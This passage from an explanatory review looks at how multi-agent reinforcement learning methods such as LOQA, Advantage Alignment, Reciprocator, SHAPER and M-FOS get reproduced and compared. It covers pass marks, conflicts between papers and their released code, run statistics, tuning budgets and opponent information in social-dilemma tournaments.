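| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Average of 3.15 | 2.97 | Entered with a flag |
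| Reciprocator, prisoner's dilemma | 5 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 with the paper's formula, 8 of 8 with the released code | Released code entered |
| LOQA, prisoner's dilemma | 2 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment, prisoner's dilemma | Published cooperation probabilities | 0 of 6 runs | Excluded |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | 33.2 or more on 2 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs, scoring about 71 | Entered with a flag, as stronger than published |
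| Reciprocator, Coin Game | See below | Uninformative | Entered with a flag |

SHAPER and LOQA each passed on one run out of three in their better check, yet SHAPER entered the tournament and LOQA did not. The difference is arguably justified. SHAPER's published results all come from matches of another length, so Lee and colleagues had to construct a pass mark. They required retraining in the tournament's format to recover at least half of the performance that a model trained in the original format lost in the tournament's format, and it recovered about 31%. LOQA failed to reproduce a result from its own paper. Choosing between a flag and exclusion still takes judgement, so an evaluator should also write down in advance what will follow a failure.

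A pass mark also has to use the same statistic as the published result. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reports a score of 1.63 in a game where seven agents harvest apples, which stop growing back if the agents take too many. That score comes from the best of ten trained agents, following the rules of an earlier contest. Someone who reproduced the method perfectly but averaged all ten runs would expect a lower score.

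### LOQA and Advantage Alignment

LOQA assumes that the opponent favours actions from which it expects a high payoff. A LOQA agent therefore adjusts its own policy to change the payoff the opponent can expect from each action. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) report that agents learn a policy close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

One success in three runs is weak evidence against this, because the 95% interval for the success rate is 6% to 79%. The pass rule is also error-prone with so few runs. A method that succeeds on 70% of runs would fail it 22% of the time, and a method that succeeds on 30% would pass it 22% of the time. With ten runs and a pass mark of six, those error rates would fall to 15% and 5%.

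The LOQA paper suggests one possible cause. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that after a while their agents cooperate so constantly that they become less likely to retaliate, which makes the policy worse. Whether a run looks like tit-for-tat could therefore depend on when training stops. The paper's text gives 4,500 training iterations for this experiment, while the figure caption gives 7,000. Nobody has shown that the stopping point explains the failed runs, but it would be easy to test by plotting the policy throughout training.

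Running the original seeds would also help. Aghajohari and colleagues, for example, list theirs as 42 to 51. If runs with those seeds succeed on the evaluator's machine and runs with new seeds fail, the published result was probably lucky. If runs with the original seeds also fail, a difference in the set-up is the more likely explanation.

The case of Advantage Alignment is different, because luck is a poor explanation for it. The method reinforces an agent's action at time t in proportion to

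A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ,

where the sum runs over earlier times k. A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, meaning how much better things went for each than it would expect on average in that situation, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the match has gone well for the agent so far, the second term favours actions that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the opponent.

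Duque and colleagues averaged ten runs in the prisoner's dilemma and describe the agents as consistently close to tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues had no successes in six runs. If all ten of Duque and colleagues' runs succeeded and both groups used the same setup, this split would arise by chance about once in 8,000 times. The two setups therefore almost certainly differed.

Lee and colleagues' version of the method could differ from the original in several ways. They report that the original team released no code for this experiment, and that a version adapted from the team's code for other games did not reproduce the result. They then rebuilt the method on LOQA's code base, so a problem in that code could affect both methods. They also had to guess the payoffs, which the original team's paper does not list. They made three runs with the payoffs from the original LOLA paper and three with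 1.5 added to each payoff.

Those two payoff tables are more similar than they look, because adding a constant to every payoff leaves the advantages unchanged in principle, though it can affect how quickly a network learns to estimate them. Multiplying the payoffs matters more. If every payoff doubles, the first term of the formula doubles but the second, a product of two advantages, quadruples, so the same β produces twice as much shaping relative to ordinary learning. Unless the code rescales the advantages, a method tuned on one payoff scale can fail on another, and running it on these two tables does not test for this.

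The six failures show that the paper's description was not enough for a competent team to get the method working. They are much weaker evidence about whether the original agents learned tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also report, from ten runs of each method, that Advantage Alignment and LOQA agents cooperate with their own kind in the Coin Game and resist an agent that always defects. But the teams behind the two methods overlap heavily, so this is not an independent check. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models, but this does not test the prisoner's dilemma result. The original payoffs and training code would help settle the question.

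Excluding both methods was reasonable because including copies known to be faulty would have made the ranking misleading. As a result, though, the tournament provides no evidence about whether DUOS would beat a working version of either.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Reciprocator's result is the clearest of the set. In the formula that Zhou and colleagues published, the extra reward is the balance of past help and harm multiplied by the effect of the agent's current action on the opponent's expected payoff. Reciprocator failed to shape its opponent in all eight runs with that formula, but succeeded in all eight with the released code. A split this extreme would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 attempts.

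An evaluator who worked only from the paper would therefore have added a Reciprocator baseline that does not shape its opponents, and might have concluded that the idea is wrong. The method works with the released code, but the paper's explanation of why it works should be re-examined, because the published formula may not describe what the successful agents were maximising.

Smaller disagreements are easy to miss. Lee and colleagues found these:

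| Method and game | Setting | Paper | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, Matching Pennies | Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Generations of training | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Memory units | 25 | 16 |

For M-FOS, the paper and the code give different learning rates, so they tested both against a naive learner. The paper's rate gave a score of 0.134 and the code's rate gave 0.194, compared with the published score of 0.20. For SHAPER, they used the 16 memory units in the code instead of the 25 stated in the paper, partly because the number of network parameters reported elsewhere in the paper matches 16.

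A paper can also give conflicting settings. For the Coin Game, the main text of the LOQA paper gives a batch of 8,192 games and a discount factor of 0.7, while a table in its appendix gives 512 and 0.96. Released code usually resolves such conflicts, but not always. In LOQA's case, the settings in the code did worse than those in the paper.

### A check that a control also passed

In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues tested whether Reciprocator could teach a naive learner to leave the other player's coins alone. They measured the share of the coins collected by the learner that were its own colour. Reciprocator passed if this share reached 0.52 on at least three of four runs and averaged at least 0.56.

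Reciprocator met both conditions, with all four runs above the single-run threshold of 0.52 and an average of 0.617. Lee and colleagues also made two control runs in which two naive learners played each other, which gave 0.473 and 0.531. They had written down beforehand that the controls must not exceed 0.52, and the second did, so they called the check uninformative.

The threshold was very low, because a player that ignores colour takes its own coins about half the time, and ordinary variation between runs can raise this share from 0.50 to 0.53. Without controls, the four runs would have counted as a clean reproduction. Their average of 0.617 is well above both controls, which is some sign that Reciprocator had an effect. A better check would start with perhaps ten control runs and set the threshold above nearly all of them.

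### Reproducing a method against each kind of opponent

Unlike in a single-player game, a method's published score in a multi-player game may be reproducible against one kind of opponent but not against another.

M-FOS passed in the Coin Game against naive learners. Lee and colleagues also ran the original code for the version that increasingly trains against another M-FOS learner, and only one of three runs reached the pass mark of 15.4 (the scores were 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42). COALA-PG, which had no released code, learned to shape naive learners even faster than its paper reports. But when trained against a mixed pool of opponents, it scored 0.035 on a check that required at least 0.5. Lee and colleagues entered COALA-PG only in the prisoner's dilemma, using the version that had passed.

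If either method's paper claims both exploitation and cooperation, the evaluator needs to test each separately, because success at exploiting naive learners is no evidence that two copies of the method will cooperate.

### The survey of 75 papers

Copying rival methods' published scores instead of rerunning the methods is risky, as the survey by Gorsane and colleagues shows. The survey covers papers that conferences accepted between 2016 and 2022, so it describes past practice.

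QMIX was the most popular algorithm in the survey, and its reported results on the same StarCraft maps differed widely from paper to paper. Gorsane and colleagues examined one map, MMM2, and found that game version and training length explained some of the variation. But papers that matched on these and every other detail they reported still had different results, so the remaining differences must come from something the papers left out. A researcher who compared a new method with the lowest published QMIX score could report a large improvement that would disappear if the comparison used the highest score.

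A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often the agents were tested or how many test games were played. In 2021, about 40% still had no ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which matter.

The choice of maps can also change which method looks better. When Gorsane and colleagues cut the original StarCraft comparison from 14 maps to six, QMIX lost its lead over VDN, and VDN seemed to learn faster. The six were two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common selection in the literature. There are 3,003 ways to pick six maps from 14, so a researcher who picks after seeing the results has many chances to find a favourable set. Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each benchmark to specify which maps to use instead.

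These papers all study teams with a shared reward, but Gorsane and colleagues' advice on reporting settings, measuring uncertainty and fixing the set of games applies equally well to social dilemmas. However, their protocol summarises each run by a single return, which isn't enough for a social dilemma. Two labs could get the same joint payoff for a method while one sees cooperation and the other sees exploitation, so a reproduction has to match each player's payoff and use the same opponents.

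### Practice since 2022

More recent work shows some improvement. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reran 11 algorithms under one framework, on shared-reward tasks such as Overcooked and moving shelves in a warehouse. EOI, EMC and MASER, which had achieved leading results in StarCraft or a football simulation, mostly did worse than standard algorithms. This supports what Gorsane and colleagues had suspected earlier, that researchers had fitted their methods too closely to StarCraft. But the benchmark still uses only five runs, and its 75% intervals are about half as wide as 95% intervals from the same runs would be.

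For games with mixed motives, *Coopetition-Gym v1* trained 16 algorithms with seven seeds each in 20 environments and released the logs, so others can recalculate the results. It also checked that every algorithm trains in every environment without crashing. This check is useful but much weaker than reproducing a published result, because an algorithm with the wrong formula can train without errors, as Reciprocator probably did on its eight failed runs.

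Lee and colleagues' checks go further than either. But Sane and colleagues based their 2026 comparison on three runs per method. A few papers can show that better practice is feasible, but it would take a new survey as large as the old one to find out how common it has become.

### Tuning effort

A faithful copy can still be badly tuned for the evaluator's game. Researchers tend to spend more time adjusting their own method than a rival's, and this alone can create a lead. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each varies between settings along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points a round. If researchers try 20 settings of their own method and keep the best, but try only one setting of the rival's, their method will lead by about 0.37 points a round on average.

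Gorsane and colleagues recommend tuning all methods with the same computing budget, but methods given equal training steps can use very different amounts of computing time. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of training steps on a given task, and in the warehouse tasks EMC took 19 days on average while MAA2C took nine hours. Gorsane and colleagues would give algorithms that learn only from their latest experience ten times as many steps as those that reuse old experience, because algorithms of the first kind learn less from each step. An evaluator should report both steps and computing time, since the method that performs best for a given number of steps may not perform best for a given amount of computing time.

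Leaving every algorithm untuned can also favour some of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used default settings, or the settings that the original authors suggest for hard tasks. Researchers had already tested the standard algorithms on several of these tasks, whereas EMC and MASER came from work on StarCraft, so the standard algorithms may have started with better settings. That is unlikely to explain all the differences in performance, because QPLEX also came from work on StarCraft and was among the most consistent algorithms, while COMA, which researchers had already tested on several of the tasks, was among the worst.

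The LOQA paper has a similar problem. Aghajohari and colleagues compared LOQA with POLA and M-FOS in the Coin Game on grids of up to 7 × 7, with three runs each. At every grid size, they ran POLA and M-FOS with the settings from those methods' code. They also kept LOQA's settings at those that suited the 3 × 3 grid, but increased its batch size to reduce noise. All LOQA runs reached the highest of three thresholds on grids up to 6 × 6, and no POLA or M-FOS run reached it on any grid larger than 3 × 3.

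POLA trained for ten hours and LOQA for at most two, so more computing time does not explain LOQA's better result. But the researchers chose the highest threshold knowing that LOQA scored much better on large grids, and they did not tune the other methods for those grids. The result is good evidence that LOQA works on larger grids with little adjustment, but weaker evidence that POLA cannot learn on them.

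In a social dilemma, the evaluator should give every method the same tuning budget and also tune them all on the same measure, against the same opponents. If the evaluator tunes one method for its payoff against naive learners and another for its payoff in self-play, the first will tend towards exploitation and the second towards cooperation, even with identical budgets. If the measure or opponents differ, the report should give them for each method.

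### Access to the opponent's policy and payoffs

Some methods win partly because they know more about their opponents. These are the differences in Lee and colleagues' matrix games:

| Method | Opponent's policy | Opponent's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS, SHAPER, COALA-PG | Not given | Not given |
| LOLA-OM, POLA-OM | Estimated from its actions | Given |
| M-FOS, naive learner | Given after each match | Not given |
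| Reciprocator | Given after each match | Given |

Reciprocator also gets its practice matches against the opponent's current policy. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM assume that the opponent learns naively, which is true of only one entrant.

If a better-informed method wins, the evaluator cannot tell whether it learns better or only had more information. Extra information can't explain a win by a less-informed method, so DUOS's first place in the prisoner's dilemma is more impressive than the scores alone suggest, although DUOS did use its opponents' policies and payoffs during its earlier training.

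The size of the advantage also depends on the opponent. SHAPER and COALA-PG remember the whole lifetime, so five cooperation probabilities cannot fully describe how they play. Methods that receive the opponent's policy therefore get only an approximation of it when the opponent is SHAPER or COALA-PG.

An evaluator can measure how much a piece of information helps by running the same method with and without it. The two versions of M-FOS come close to this. M-FOS reads the opponent's policy, while M-FOS-H reads the actions from the last match. Against the seven opponents that both faced in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged 2.04 points a round and M-FOS-H averaged 1.83. In Matching Pennies, M-FOS-H scored higher, with 0.05 compared with 0.02 for M-FOS. Seeing the policy may have helped only in the prisoner's dilemma, but the two versions also have different networks, and there are no published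 results for M-FOS-H in these games to check its scores against.

Another solution is to change the game so that all players have the same information. Duque and colleagues did this in a negotiation game where two players divide items. Normally each player knows only how much it values the items. Advantage Alignment also learns from the opponent's payoffs, which would have given it an unfair advantage over PPO, so they made both players' values public. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result no longer covers negotiations with private values.

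The opposite approach is to remove the extra information. The published version of LOQA uses the opponent's actual estimates of each action's value. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that an agent could estimate these values itself. It would have to do so in a tournament against strangers, where even a perfect copy of LOQA could score lower than in the original experiments.
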